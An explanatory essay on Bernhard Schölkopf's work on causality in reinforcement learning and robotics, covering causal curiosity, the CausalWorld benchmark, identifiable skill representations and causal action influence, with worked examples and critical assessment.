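# Bernhard Schölkopf's work on causality in reinforcement learning and robotics

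## Why does Schölkopf want agents to learn by intervening?

Bernhard Schölkopf is a German computer scientist who studies machine learning and causality. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems since 2011 and has headed the ELLIS Institute since 2023, both in Tübingen. He studied physics and mathematics, worked first on kernel methods (statistical techniques for finding patterns in data), and later moved most of his research to causality. He and many co-authors argue that machines need models of both what tends to occur together and what their actions cause.

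Much of that argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains an agent, such as a robot, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given their actions, and they can use it to try out plans before they act.

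A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and it can predict the results of interventions. Intervening means setting a variable from outside, written do(X = x), instead of just observing its value. In *From statistical to causal learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) define cause in terms of interventions. By their definition, X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X that give Y different distributions when X is set to them.

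### A box of blocks

Suppose a box holds 50 red blocks, 45 of them heavy, and 50 blue blocks, 5 of them heavy. When a robot pushes the blocks, only the light ones move. After pushing every block, the robot will find that red predicts "does not move" with probability 45/50 = 0.9.

Now someone draws a block at random and paints it red. Paint does not change weight, and half the blocks in the box are heavy, so this block will stay put with probability 50/100 = 0.5. In symbols:

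- P(does not move | red) = 0.9
- P(does not move | do(red)) = 0.5

Painting a random block blue also gives 0.5, so colour has no causal effect on movement, even though it predicts movement. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen make the same point with a toy example of two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait reduces the trait, but knocking out the other gene, which only shares a cause with the trait, has no effect. A biologist could not tell from the two correlations alone which gene is which.

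In Leopoldina's *Don't chase after the Americans*, an interview from late 2023, Schölkopf said that finding causes is "impossible with data alone", but possible if you can "wiggle one variable, so to speak, and see how the other one changes". His technical work, however, describes cases where a statistician can tell cause from effect without intervening. If an effect is a smooth function of its cause plus independent noise, the data usually fit that description in only one direction, unless the function is linear and the noise Gaussian. So "data alone" has to mean data without assumptions of that sort. He also said in the interview that it may be enough for conditions to change by themselves, and gave his team's search for exoplanets in telescope data as an example.

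### From changed conditions to a small repair

*Towards Causal Representation Learning*, a 2021 review by Schölkopf, Locatello and five colleagues, makes the argument most fully. It begins with the conditions under which ordinary machine learning works well. If new data come from the same distribution as the training data, prediction is enough, and several kinds of algorithm have been proven to reach the lowest achievable error given enough data. A robot that can see only colour and predicts that red blocks will stay put will be right nine times in ten, as long as nobody interferes with the box.

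Trouble starts when somebody does. To describe what changes, Schölkopf and colleagues use structural causal models, in which an assignment generates each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

Here PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i, and U_i for the noise. Suppose the maker painted nine in ten heavy blocks red and nine in ten light blocks blue. The model then has three lines, which produce the weight, the colour from the weight, and the movement from the weight. An intervention changes a line. Painting a block red replaces the colour line with a constant, which is called a hard intervention. Adopting a new painting rule is a soft intervention, because it replaces the colour line with a different function rather than a constant. A change in conditions, such as new lighting or a worn gripper, counts as an unannounced intervention.

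The argument depends on an assumption called independent causal mechanisms. Under this assumption, the world consists of separate processes, each of which can change without changing the others, and knowing one of them gives no information about the rest. The review's example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so the joint statistics of altitude and temperature differ. But altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both, so a model that stores this relation separately can learn it in one country and reuse it in the other.

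From the assumption the authors draw a hypothesis, the sparse mechanism shift: a small natural change in conditions usually alters only a few of the processes. The blocks show why this would matter to a learner. A causal model of the box factorises as

P(weight) × P(colour | weight) × P(movement | weight).

Suppose the maker now paints six blocks in ten red, whatever they weigh. Only the middle factor, P(colour | weight), changes, so the robot can relearn it and keep the rest. A model that stores the same facts the other way round, as P(colour) × P(weight | colour) × P(movement | weight), would have to relearn two of its three factors. The share of red blocks rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance that a red block is heavy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance that a blue one is heavy rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In a model with hundreds of variables the difference could be very large, so Schölkopf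 and his co-authors expect a causal learner to need fewer examples to adapt.

That expectation is a hypothesis that could fail in any given case. "Toward Causal Representation Learning" says only that small changes "tend to" be sparse. Sparsity also depends on choosing the right variables. If someone dims the lights, one causal variable changes, but so does every pixel in the camera image. A robot that receives pixels must therefore discover variables such as "weight" and "position" before it can benefit from sparsity. This problem is called causal representation learning. According to the review, researchers have no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and they often lack algorithms that scale even in the cases they understand.

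### What is special about reinforcement learning

Schölkopf and colleagues consider reinforcement learning closer to causality than mainstream machine learning because the agent produces its own data, while most machine learning uses data that someone else collected. By acting, an agent that learns from the results of its current policy estimates interventional probabilities of the form P(return | state, do(action)), which describe the total reward that follows if it takes a given action in a given state.

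In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions, so it loses some of the advantage of intervening. Suppose a human operator felt each block's weight before deciding how hard to push, and the log records only the pushes and the outcomes. If the operator pushed heavy blocks hardest and they still didn't move, a naive learner will conclude that pushing harder keeps blocks still. To do better, it must work out what would have happened if the operator had acted differently, which is a causal question.

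The review also describes two familiar weaknesses of reinforcement learning. Agents often need a prohibitive amount of experience, and when data are limited, tiny changes to the look or mechanics of an environment can make them fail. Schölkopf and his co-authors suggest that agents should experiment, as developmental psychologists say children do, and learn which relations stay the same across environments. An agent that represents its environment as separate mechanisms would not have to relearn all of them after a change. They cite work in which counterfactual reasoning (asking what would have happened under another action) improved data efficiency. Their account of robustness is more a proposal than a result, and they add that how to formalise generalisation in reinforcement learning remains an open question.

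### Does a world model have to be causal by design?

The review considers an obvious alternative, which is to train one huge model of an environment's dynamics on a great many interventions and let it generalise. It concedes that bigger models trained on more data often beat the benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation, which test performance under conditions that differ from those in training. But it argues that nobody can check in advance whether the data were diverse enough, and that the error on an unseen kind of change can be arbitrarily large.

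This is true, but it does not favour causal learners. Elsewhere, the review acknowledges that a predictor trained for robustness across several environments has the same problem if those environments do not cover the possible ones. A stronger reply is that a learner that uses causal assumptions should do better than one that does not, if those assumptions are correct. The dispute is then about whether the assumptions hold where robots work, and whether anyone can build them into a large model without giving up more than they gain.

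Schölkopf co-authored *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong et al., 2024), which argues that current foundation models, large models that serve many tasks, are insufficient for embodied agents, which act physically, because the models rest on correlations. It also argues that a good world model must predict the consequences of actions, including those the agent did not take. In the paper's example, a model should predict that a cup will break if the robot skips opening the drawer, and should ignore the cup's colour. Microsoft Research led the paper, and Schölkopf is one of 14 authors but not among the eight credited with equal contribution, so not every line can be read as his view.

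Gupta and colleagues want robots to learn from video as well as from intervention, because recordings that label each action are scarce and expensive, while the internet is full of video. They call the best way of using that video an open question. They think training on existing data may be enough in some settings, but expect that robust performance across many tasks will also require new interaction.

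They also reject, as a "misconception", the idea that predictive models cannot be causal. A model trained only on observations may attribute an effect to an action when a hidden common cause produced it. A model trained on the results of active interventions can predict the consequences correctly, and they count such a model as causal "even without explicit causal theory considerations". This considerably weakens the word "essential" in the title. If any model that correctly predicts the effects of actions is causal, hardly anyone would deny that a planning robot needs one. The interesting question is whether it helps to build in graphs, separate mechanisms or sparsity. Here they are critical of their own field, writing that existing causal world models fail to generalise across domains and tasks and cannot handle several kinds of sensory input efficiently. For the broader claim they rely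 on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which says that an agent able to generalise under changed conditions must have learned a causal model.

In a 2024 interview on the Causal Bandits Podcast, *From Physics to Causal AI & Back*, Schölkopf draws on the idea of Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, that thinking is acting in an imagined space. For a machine to do that, he says, "the representations have to include a notion of intervention". He points out that brains keep copies of their own motor commands alongside sensory input. For an animal, the benefit of acting in imagination is being able to "learn without having to risk your life every time". For example, someone who falls ill after a meal can think back over what was different about it.

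In the same conversation he says that AI researchers had been too quick to dismiss "stupid correlational learning", and calls today's systems "a very compelling demonstration how far we can get" with it. He thinks that much of what people do may also rest on correlation, and that many skills are easier to learn directly in the world than through a model. The rest of his case is mostly about efficiency. An animal has a finite brain and cannot train on the whole internet, so it has to reuse what it learns. Once its visual system can correct for the changing colour of daylight when judging whether an apple is ripe, it can use the same correction for pears and faces. A robot with a few hours of experience is closer to the animal's situation than a language model is.

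Schölkopf's more recent public statements continue this theme but add little argument. In 2026 he co-founded KE:SAI, a non-profit laboratory for world models and robotics. In the announcement published by Tübingen AI Center, he looks forward to "scalable, open-source breakthroughs in world modeling" but doesn't mention interventions. The laboratory plans to develop compact representations of the world so that robots can learn efficiently in simulation, beginning with self-driving. The title announced for his June 2026 *ELLIS Distinguished Lecture* at Aalto University, "From language models to causal world models: A tale of spurious correlations", was more explicit about causality. He had already given a workshop talk called *Causal World Models* in 2021.

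### Three claims, and a problem with motors

The case for learning by intervention bundles together three claims that can come apart:

1. Acting reveals causes that watching would leave hidden.
2. Knowing causes saves experience, so that an agent reaches a given level of performance with less of it (better sample efficiency).
3. Causal world models are more robust when conditions change.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A robot might repaint blocks until it is sure that colour does not matter, but use more trials than a plain learner needs for the whole task. That would support the first claim and count against the second. Or the robot might learn quickly and then fail on a slippery floor because friction never varied in training. A large network might cope with the slippery floor because its training data was varied, even if nobody built causal structure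 into it.

Even the first claim needs care, because a robot controls only its motors. Setting a joint's torque is an intervention on the joint, but whether it is also an intervention on a block depends on where the block is. If the arm sweeps through empty air, the block does not move, and if the arm jolts the table, all the blocks move at once. Schölkopf and colleagues call an intervention "uncertain" when the learner does not know which variable it has affected.

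The box of blocks poses a subtler version of the problem. Pushing a block changes the force on it but not its colour or weight, so a robot could push all 100 blocks a thousand times and still find that red ones stay put nine times in ten. To separate the effects of colour and weight, it would have to repaint some blocks or find an action, such as lifting, to see that the five light red blocks behave like every other light block. "Causal Curiosity" (2021) rewards a robot for finding such actions. A measure called causal action influence addresses the empty-air case by estimating how much the robot's action can affect a given object in the current situation.

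## How can a robot find experiments that isolate one cause?

Suppose a robot pushes a block and the block doesn't move. The block may be heavy or the floor may be rough, and pushing harder won't reveal which. If the robot grasps the block and tries to lift it, only the block's weight determines whether it comes up. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a reward for finding actions like the lift, whose outcome depends on one cause. Sumedh Sontakke of the University of Southern California is the first author, and Schölkopf is the last of the four.

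Causal curiosity rewards an agent for finding an action whose outcomes sort a collection of environments into two clear groups, such as those where a block rises and those where it doesn't. The reward is intrinsic, meaning the agent computes it from its own experience and not from success at a set task. Earlier forms of curiosity reward an agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict.

The hidden properties behind such differences are what Sontakke and colleagues call causal factors. A property h, such as mass, qualifies if some sequence of actions a makes its effect visible in two ways. Setting h to different values must change what the robot is likely to observe:

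p(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ p(o | do(h = v′), a)

Here o is the whole trajectory of observations. The trajectories must also fall into separate groups, with at least a minimum distance between them.

The robot cannot carry out the intervention in this formula, because the experimenters set the masses. It only chooses actions that reveal or hide the effect of mass, so it learns by intervening in a weaker sense than the do-notation implies.

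### The search

The robot starts with a set of training environments, each containing one block, and searches for an experiment as follows:

1. A planner samples 30 sequences of six motor commands at random.
2. The robot runs each sequence in every environment, and the simulator resets the environment after each run.
3. For each sequence, a simple model sorts the outcomes into two clusters. The sequence scores well if the clusters are tight and far apart.
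4. The planner shifts its sampling towards the best tenth of the sequences and tries again, for ten rounds in all.
5. The winning sequence becomes the experiment, and each environment receives a one-bit label, 0 or 1, for the cluster it landed in.
6. The robot repeats the whole search within each cluster to find an experiment for the next factor.

With five environments, one experiment takes 30 × 10 × 5 = 1,500 trials.

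The last step separates one factor from another. Once the robot has sorted the blocks by mass, it looks for a new experiment using only the heavy blocks, where mass varies less and the effect of another factor, such as size, can be easier to see. This is closer to what statisticians call stratifying, as when a doctor compares only patients of the same age, though Sontakke and colleagues describe it as an intervention on the robot's beliefs. If the robot has mislabelled some blocks, the error carries over into later comparisons.

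### Why reward two tight clusters?

The justification comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information something contains by the length of its shortest description. Each independent cause that affects an outcome adds its own information, so an outcome with many causes should take longer to describe than an outcome with one. This assumes that causal mechanisms are independent, since causes that depended on each other could cancel out. To find an action that exposes a single cause, the robot should therefore look for outcomes with short descriptions.

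Nobody can compute the shortest possible description in general, so the method uses a practical substitute, minimum description length. The robot seeks the actions that minimise

L(M) + L(O | M),

where L(M) is the length of a model and L(O | M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained about the outcomes O. The authors fix the model in advance as two clusters, which makes L(M) constant. Only the leftover part depends on the actions, and it is short when every outcome lies close to one of two typical outcomes.

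In practice the score is the gap between the clusters minus the spread of each. Take four invented cases, with a single number for each outcome:

| Block and floor | Lift (cm) | Push (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Light, smooth | 10 | 10 |
| Light, rough | 9 | 6 |
| Heavy, smooth | 1 | 4 |
| Heavy, rough | 0 | 0 |

The lifts form the clusters {10, 9} and {1, 0}. The gap between the nearest members is 8 and each cluster has a spread of 1, so the score is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. Splitting the pushes into equal halves gives {10, 6} and {4, 0}, with a score of 2 − 4 − 4 = −6. Splitting off only the longest push would raise the score to −2, still far below the lifts' 6. The paper compares whole trajectories of the block instead of single numbers, using a distance measure that allows for differences in speed.

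The same arithmetic shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that an experiment isolates one cause. Suppose a weaker push moves a block only if the block is light and the floor is smooth. The outcomes are 10, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. This is higher than the lift's score, even though the push depends on two causes. An experiment that depends on one cause can also score badly if the effect is gradual. Lifts of 9, 6, 3 and 0 cm would score 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. The score rewards sharp thresholds, which often come from one cause but don't have to.

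Early in the search, the robot's fingers may also miss the block. Every outcome is then 0 and the score is 0, which is better than the −6 for the ordinary push. The robot has to produce something like a lift by chance before the reward can guide it. Causal action influence can serve as an exploration signal until then.

### The testbed

Sontakke and colleagues ran their block experiments in *CausalWorld*, a simulator built by Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, including Schölkopf (2020). In it, a robot with three fingers, each with three joints, moves blocks to fill a target shape. Success is measured by the fraction of the shape that the blocks fill. Tasks range from pushing one block to building towers.

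An experimenter can separately change almost any property of this world, including gravity, friction, colours, the weight of the robot's fingers, and the size, mass and position of the blocks. For each variable, the benchmark defines two ranges, A for training and B for testing. Block mass, for example, runs from 0.015 to 0.045 kg in A and from 0.045 to 0.1 kg in B. Twelve evaluation protocols each vary certain variables over 200 episodes and leave the rest at their defaults, so a researcher can see which kinds of change make an agent fail.

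Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents, using three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, four tasks, three training regimes and five random seeds. Given enough experience, the agents learned to push, pick up and place a single block, but none learned to stack two. In the pushing task, agents trained with only one goal coped with new starting positions for the block, probably because they had knocked it around so much while learning. They did poorly when the goal moved, while agents trained with varied goals handled new ones well.

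When Ahmed and colleagues randomised all the variables at once, the agents rarely learned anything useful, even after 100 million time steps. One explanation they offer is that no single strategy works for every combination of values, and the agents did not know which combination they were facing. Causal curiosity gives an agent a crude version of that information.

Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues (2020), in *TriFinger*, describe the physical counterpart of the simulated robot, an open-source machine that costs about $5,000. It has three cameras to record its workspace, and it limits its motor commands so that a learning algorithm can make erratic movements without breaking it. They trained it from scratch to reach target points to within about 2 cm, using 23 minutes of movement. They warn that results from simulation often fail on real robots, because a slight difference in an object's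 shape can greatly change how it moves on contact.

Sontakke and colleagues ran their experiments only in simulation. The real robot's motors are suited to objects of up to a few hundred grams, so the 0.7 kg blocks in their hardest test would probably be too heavy for it.

### What the robot discovered

Sontakke and colleagues used three sets of environments:

- 5 environments in which only mass varied, from 0.1 to 0.5 kg;
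- 30 in which mass and size varied;
- 60 in which mass and size varied and the block could be a cube or a sphere.

In the largest set, the search produced a tree of labels in which each level matched one of the three factors. To sort blocks by mass, the robot learned to grasp and lift them, in some runs using the arena wall for support. To tell spheres from cubes, it learned a gentle push that made the spheres roll. It also learned to toss a block, and to lift and spin one. In another simulator, a virtual "half-cheetah" learned a front flip to gauge its own mass.

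The experiment the robot found depended partly on what it could observe. It learned to lift the block when the researchers gave it only the block's height, and to test mass by pushing when they gave it only one horizontal coordinate. Pushing worked because they kept friction constant. None of the block experiments varied both mass and friction, so they did not test the example that motivates the paper.

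Learning one of these behaviours took about 2.5 times less data than training a similar planner on an external reward for the task. When fine-tuned on two tasks, lifting a block to a set height and sending it off in a set direction, the curious planner learned faster than one trained from scratch and ended at about the same level. This supports the claim that experimenting reduces the experience a robot needs, though the lifting task favours a robot that has already taught itself to lift.

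Combining the two rewards from the start worked worse. The robot earns the curiosity reward by finding a lift that raises some of the blocks and fails on the others, because this creates two clusters, but it earns the task reward by lifting all of them.

### Does knowing the cause help with new blocks?

The transfer experiment matters more for Schölkopf's argument because it tests performance outside the training range. The robot had to move a block to a given place and orientation. It trained in 10 environments with block masses of 0.1 to 0.5 kg, then had to move blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg without further training. A second version also varied the size of the training blocks. The robot first ran its experiments to get a one-bit label for each factor, and the policy received these labels along with the usual observations.

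Over 10 random seeds, the curious agent did significantly better than two agents that received no labels: a "generalist" trained in the same environments and a "specialist" trained only on the heavy test blocks. Its lead over the generalist grew when two factors varied instead of one.

This is evidence that a label for a hidden cause can help with unfamiliar objects, but it is quite narrow. A one-bit label cannot distinguish a 0.7 kg block from a 0.75 kg one, or either from the heaviest training block. The policy can learn something like "use more force on heavy blocks", which happens to work for blocks 40 or 50 per cent heavier than any in training. The tests included only heavier blocks, because large, light ones tended to end up at the goal by accident.

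The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from causal curiosity. The generalist had no information about mass, so the result mostly shows that such information is useful. A better baseline would have been an existing method that infers a hidden variable from the agent's first few actions. Sontakke and colleagues criticise such methods for not separating the factors, but did not include one in the transfer test.

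Even the usefulness of the information may depend on the task. In *Exploring CausalWorld*, a study with Yan Jin, Wang (2024) trained agents to push blocks in the same simulator and found that giving them environmental variables such as weight and friction could make them perform worse. Wang suggests that the extra inputs distracted the agents from the position of the goal. Wang mentions this only in passing and used a different algorithm, so it is hardly a refutation, but it is some reason to doubt that an agent will benefit from every true fact about its environment.

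### What the designers supplied

Here the designers decided what to vary, which is much of a scientist's work. They chose mass, size and shape, prepared blocks with different values of each, and had the robot run the same movements on all of them from the same starting positions. A robot in a kitchen would have to find its own heavy and light objects, and it could not reset the room after each attempt.

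The robot also received the position and orientation of each block as numbers, so it never had to discover its variables from pixels, which would have been hard. Wang tried several image encoders in CausalWorld, and the agents failed to learn with any of them, possibly because the fingers take up so little of each image.

*GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, loosens the first restriction a little. It uses the curiosity score to detect a change in something that never varied in training. Suppose a robot that has trained on blocks of many masses suddenly fails to lift one. The block may be heavy, or a motor may have broken. The robot gathers the training environments that look most similar to the new one, in this case those with heavy blocks, and searches for an action that separates the new environment from them. If the new environment ends up in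 its own cluster, the robot concludes that the cause is unfamiliar.

In the block simulator, this method raised no false alarms and caught every change in the rate at which the robot received observations. It was less reliable when the changes were small. With two of the simulated walking bodies, it often missed a 20 per cent change in body mass, and it had difficulty detecting gravity that was slightly different from normal. It also discovered that letting the body fall measures gravity regardless of mass.

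The number of experiments the original method needs is harder to fix. Because the robot searches again in every cluster, each factor requires twice as many experiments as the one before. Three factors require 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments, and ten require 1,023. The robot would also need enough training environments to fill all those clusters. Classifying a new environment takes far fewer experiments, since the robot follows only one branch of the tree and runs one experiment per factor.

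Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth. They reply that their method follows the one-factor-at-a-time approach, in which a scientist varies one thing and holds the rest constant, and that human experimenters face the same problem. They say that learning about causes takes a lot of work and that this approach remains standard in science.

This reply isn't very convincing. A cook can test ten ingredients one at a time with 11 dishes, by making a fixed recipe and then changing each ingredient once. This approach is usually criticized for missing interactions, such as salt mattering more when there is less sugar. When data are hard to collect, statisticians generally prefer to vary several factors together, using designs that test only a well-chosen fraction of the combinations. The doubling comes from the tree, because the robot searches afresh in each branch. If mass and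 shape really are independent mechanisms, a lift that sorts cubes by mass should often sort spheres too, perhaps with a different grip, so the robot could reuse it.

### A proof about diverse behaviour

Causal curiosity comes with no proof that its labels match the true causes. A later paper, *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), proves a result about what an agent can recover by acting in varied ways. It studies an existing method called Contrastive Successor Features. Schölkopf and Wieland Brendel jointly supervised the work, which was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026.

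Their example is a robot that explores a maze with only a camera. The hidden state s includes its position and orientation, and the robot sees an image o. A neural network φ turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. During training, the robot repeatedly draws a random direction z, called a skill, and receives the reward

(φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z,

where o and o′ are the images before and after a step. The reward is high if the step moved the features in direction z. At the same time, the network learns to produce features from which one can guess the skill. The robot thus learns many distinguishable ways of moving, along with a description of the world in which they differ.

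Under the theorem's conditions, φ(o) = As, where A is a fixed matrix, so the features equal the hidden state up to a linear transformation. The robot's map of the maze may be rotated, stretched or skewed, but the distortion is the same everywhere, and a single matrix would correct it.

The conditions are demanding:

- The skills must span all the dimensions of the state.
- For each skill, the changes in state must cluster around that skill's direction in a particular bell-shaped way, and across all skills they must be spread evenly over every direction.
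- An ideal observer must be able to tell from any change in state which skill produced it.
- Two different states must never produce the same image.
- Training must reach the best possible solution.

Reizinger and colleagues cite earlier measurements of the learned features as evidence for the bell shape and the even spread. Those measurements are encouraging, but the theorem requires the condition to hold for the true states, and a real body can rarely move with equal ease in every direction.

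Diversity here means having many distinct behaviours, which is similar to causal curiosity's search for actions with distinct outcomes. Completely random movement therefore does not count as diverse. If the robot acts at random under every skill, nobody can infer the skill from the result, and the method has nothing to learn from.

Causal curiosity labels properties that stay fixed within an environment, such as a block's mass, and tries to give each its own bit, whereas the theorem concerns variables that change as the robot moves. Mass could not be one of these variables, because the theorem requires changes to spread over every direction and mass never changes from one step to the next. The linear transformation may also blend several variables into each feature, and the theorem does not identify which variables cause which. It therefore does not solve the problem of the weak push, which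 scored 10 while testing two causes at once.

In experiments with simulated walking bodies, the learned features matched the true state closely when the agent received the state as input. When it received camera images instead, the features still matched well, but their changes between steps matched only moderately. Training with a fixed set of skills that was too small led to worse exploration and a poorer match, as the theory predicts. When the agent had fewer features than there were state variables, it could no longer recover the full state by a linear map, but it still performed well on new tasks.

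## How can a robot tell when its actions affect an object?

A robot arm can move a block only when its hand is close enough to touch it. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) let a simulated robot arm move at random over a table with an object on it. The arm could affect the object in only 3.3 per cent of time steps. From the other steps, the robot could learn how its arm moves, but nothing about handling objects. A robot that uses causal curiosity to search for experiments has the same problem until its fingers touch a block.

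Seitzer and his co-authors propose that the robot estimate how much its next action could affect a chosen object. It can then concentrate its practice on situations where its actions could have a large effect.

### Local causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the variables are the current states of the robot and each object, the robot's action, and all the states one time step later. Almost any object can affect any other at some point, so a graph that covers every situation has arrows from everything to everything, which isn't much use.

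A local causal graph contains only the arrows that are active in a particular situation. It has an arrow from the robot's action to the block's next position when the robot's hand is beside the block, but not when the hand is on the far side of the table. When the arrow is present, Seitzer and colleagues call the robot "in control" of the block.

They expect these local graphs to have few arrows, because most things affect only what is near them, and only occasionally. They suggest that this also helps explain the sparse mechanism shift. Natural changes would alter few processes because whatever causes a change has a limited reach. They do not test this argument.

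### Measuring influence

Causal action influence is the mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′, given the present state s:

C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If knowing the action doesn't help to predict the block, the influence is zero. Suppose the robot has two actions, push and pause, and picks each half the time:

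| Situation | Block moves after a push | Block moves after a pause | Influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | never | never | 0 |
| In reach, reliable push | always | never | 0.69 |
| In reach, unreliable push | 90% of the time | never | 0.53 |

A nat is a unit of information, and one fair coin toss carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. In the last row, the block moves with probability 0.45, so someone who does not know the action has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about whether it will move. Learning that the robot paused removes all of that uncertainty, while learning that it pushed leaves 0.33 nats, so on average 0.16 nats remain. The influence is the difference between 0.69 and 0.16, which is 0.53 nats.

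A block on a randomly shaking table would be hard to predict, but the robot's influence on it would be zero if the block shook the same way whatever the robot did.

The measure depends on how the robot picks its actions. If it always paused, its influence would be zero even beside the block, because there would be no other action to compare. Seitzer and colleagues therefore calculate influence as if the robot chose uniformly at random. They prove that every rule for picking actions with "full support", meaning that it gives every action some chance, gives the same answer about whether the robot has control. If the robot has control, at least two actions lead to different predictions for the block, and a full-support rule can pick both, so the influence is above zero. If the influence is zero under a full-support rule, it is therefore zero under every other rule too. The size of a nonzero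 influence still depends on the rule.

The robot does not know the true probabilities, so it estimates them:

1. A neural network learns from the robot's experience to predict the object's next position, given the present state and an action. Each prediction is a bell curve with a mean and a variance.
2. For the situation in question, the program draws 64 random actions and the network predicts the outcome of each.
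3. The program averages the 64 predictions, to get the outcome one would expect without knowing the action.
4. It calculates how far each prediction is from this average, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The mean of the 64 results is the estimated influence.

The robot carries out none of these 64 actions, so this is a modest example of acting in imagination, an idea Schölkopf takes from Lorenz. If only one action in 1,000 would touch the block, a random sample of 64 will miss it about 94 per cent of the time. Seitzer and colleagues found that the sample size made little difference overall, but they expect it to matter in borderline cases.

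### Detecting control

The main test was FetchPickAndPlace, a standard simulated task in which an arm with a gripper carries an object to a target position. The researchers scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every situation with influence above every situation without it. The arm had influence in 45 per cent of the test steps, so a random ranking would score about 0.45.

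Causal action influence scored 0.96. A contact sensor scored 0.77, presumably because it misses moments when the hand is not touching the object but could reach it in the next step. A third method, from earlier work by Silviu Pitis and colleagues, measures how heavily a transformer network relies on the action when it predicts the object. It scored 0.44, no better than guessing.

The reference answers in this test were approximate. Seitzer and colleagues calculated how far the hand could travel in one step and counted the robot as in control if the object lay within that range. In one episode, the hand hovered near the object after a brief touch, and their measure missed the influence that this rule detected. The measure was also less accurate on the data from random movement, where influence was rare.

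### Putting the measure to work

Seitzer and colleagues then used the measure to speed up learning in three ways. They ran each experiment with 10 random seeds. They started from a strong algorithm that already learns from failed attempts by treating each one as a successful attempt to put the object where it ended up.

An agent rewarded only for influencing an object, with no task, learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Holding the object brings a high reward because it then follows the hand in every direction, so its next position depends heavily on the agent's action. Adding the influence reward to the ordinary task reward let the agent reach 60 per cent success four times faster. If the influence reward is too large, the agent will pursue influence at the expense of the task.

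The original algorithm explores by acting at random 30 per cent of the time. The modified agent instead draws a random sample of actions and picks the one whose predicted outcome is furthest from the average. If one action in ten would move the block, its outcome is 2.30 nats from the average and each of the others is 0.11 nats away, so the agent picks the action that would move the block. This made learning about twice as efficient. Seitzer and colleagues compare the agent to an experimenter who intervenes to test a belief and revises it if the result is surprising.

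The algorithm stores past episodes and learns from them repeatedly. The modified version replays influential episodes more often, ranking them by total influence and giving the top episode a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. It reached 60 per cent success 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than standard prioritised replay, which favours steps where the agent's estimate of future reward was most wrong. It also did at least as well as a method that uses privileged knowledge of the physics to find episodes in which the arm transferred energy to the object. One task used a rotating table, which moved the object without the robot's help, so the object's movement alone did not show that the robot had influenced it.

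Of the three methods, influence-based replay helped most when used alone. Combining it with one or both of the others cut the experience needed by a factor of 4 to 10 compared with the original algorithm, and the full combination reached up to 95 per cent success in FetchPickAndPlace after 3,000 episodes. Influence-based replay roughly doubled the computing time for a run of fixed length, from four hours to eight. The extra time would be worthwhile on a real robot, where experience is hard to collect, but all these experiments were in simulation.

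The results support the claim that robots with causal knowledge need less experience to learn. However, some of the gain may come from telling the robot which object matters. Seitzer and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot for visiting situations where several learned models disagree. The best version of this reward used only the object's position, and they call it "a viable alternative" to their own method.

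### What is causal about it?

The measure shows whether the robot has control in a situation, but not which action caused an outcome. Seitzer and colleagues use a "but-for" test, which counts an action as a cause if some other action would have led to a different outcome. Suppose the hand is beside the block and moves away, leaving the block where it was. A push would have moved the block, so moving away counts as a cause of the block staying put. By this test, every action is a cause whenever the robot has control. This is fine for deciding where the robot should practise, but not for assigning blame when something goes wrong.

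Mutual information is also a statistical quantity, and it measures causal influence only if no hidden variable affects both the action and the object. Weight was such a variable when the human operator felt each block before pushing it. Seitzer and colleagues rule out such variables by assuming that the robot observes the full state.

With that assumption, the measure's average over situations equals a measure of causal strength that Schölkopf had earlier developed with Dominik Janzing and others, which quantifies how much would change if one cut the arrow from cause to effect and fed the effect a random input instead.

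Causal action influence is also closely related to empowerment, an older measure of control that researchers use to motivate exploration. One-step empowerment is the most information an agent could send to the next state by choosing its actions in the best way. Causal action influence assumes the agent chooses at random, so it can't exceed empowerment. If one action in ten reliably moves a block and the rest leave it alone, random choice gives an influence of 0.33 nats. An agent that used the effective action half the time would get 0.69 nats, which is the empowerment. Causal action influence is easier to compute because it requires no search for the best way of choosing actions.

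Empowerment usually covers the whole state, so a robot can score well just by moving its own arm. Causal action influence avoids this problem because it is specific to an object, but someone has to choose the object.

Some evidence suggests that control matters for human exploration too. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, an open-ended game. People's progress was consistently correlated with empowerment and with the variety of states they visited, but not with information gain. Variety levelled off while empowerment kept rising, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that control matters more later in exploration. The correlation doesn't show that people were seeking control, though, because getting further in the game may itself give players more of it.

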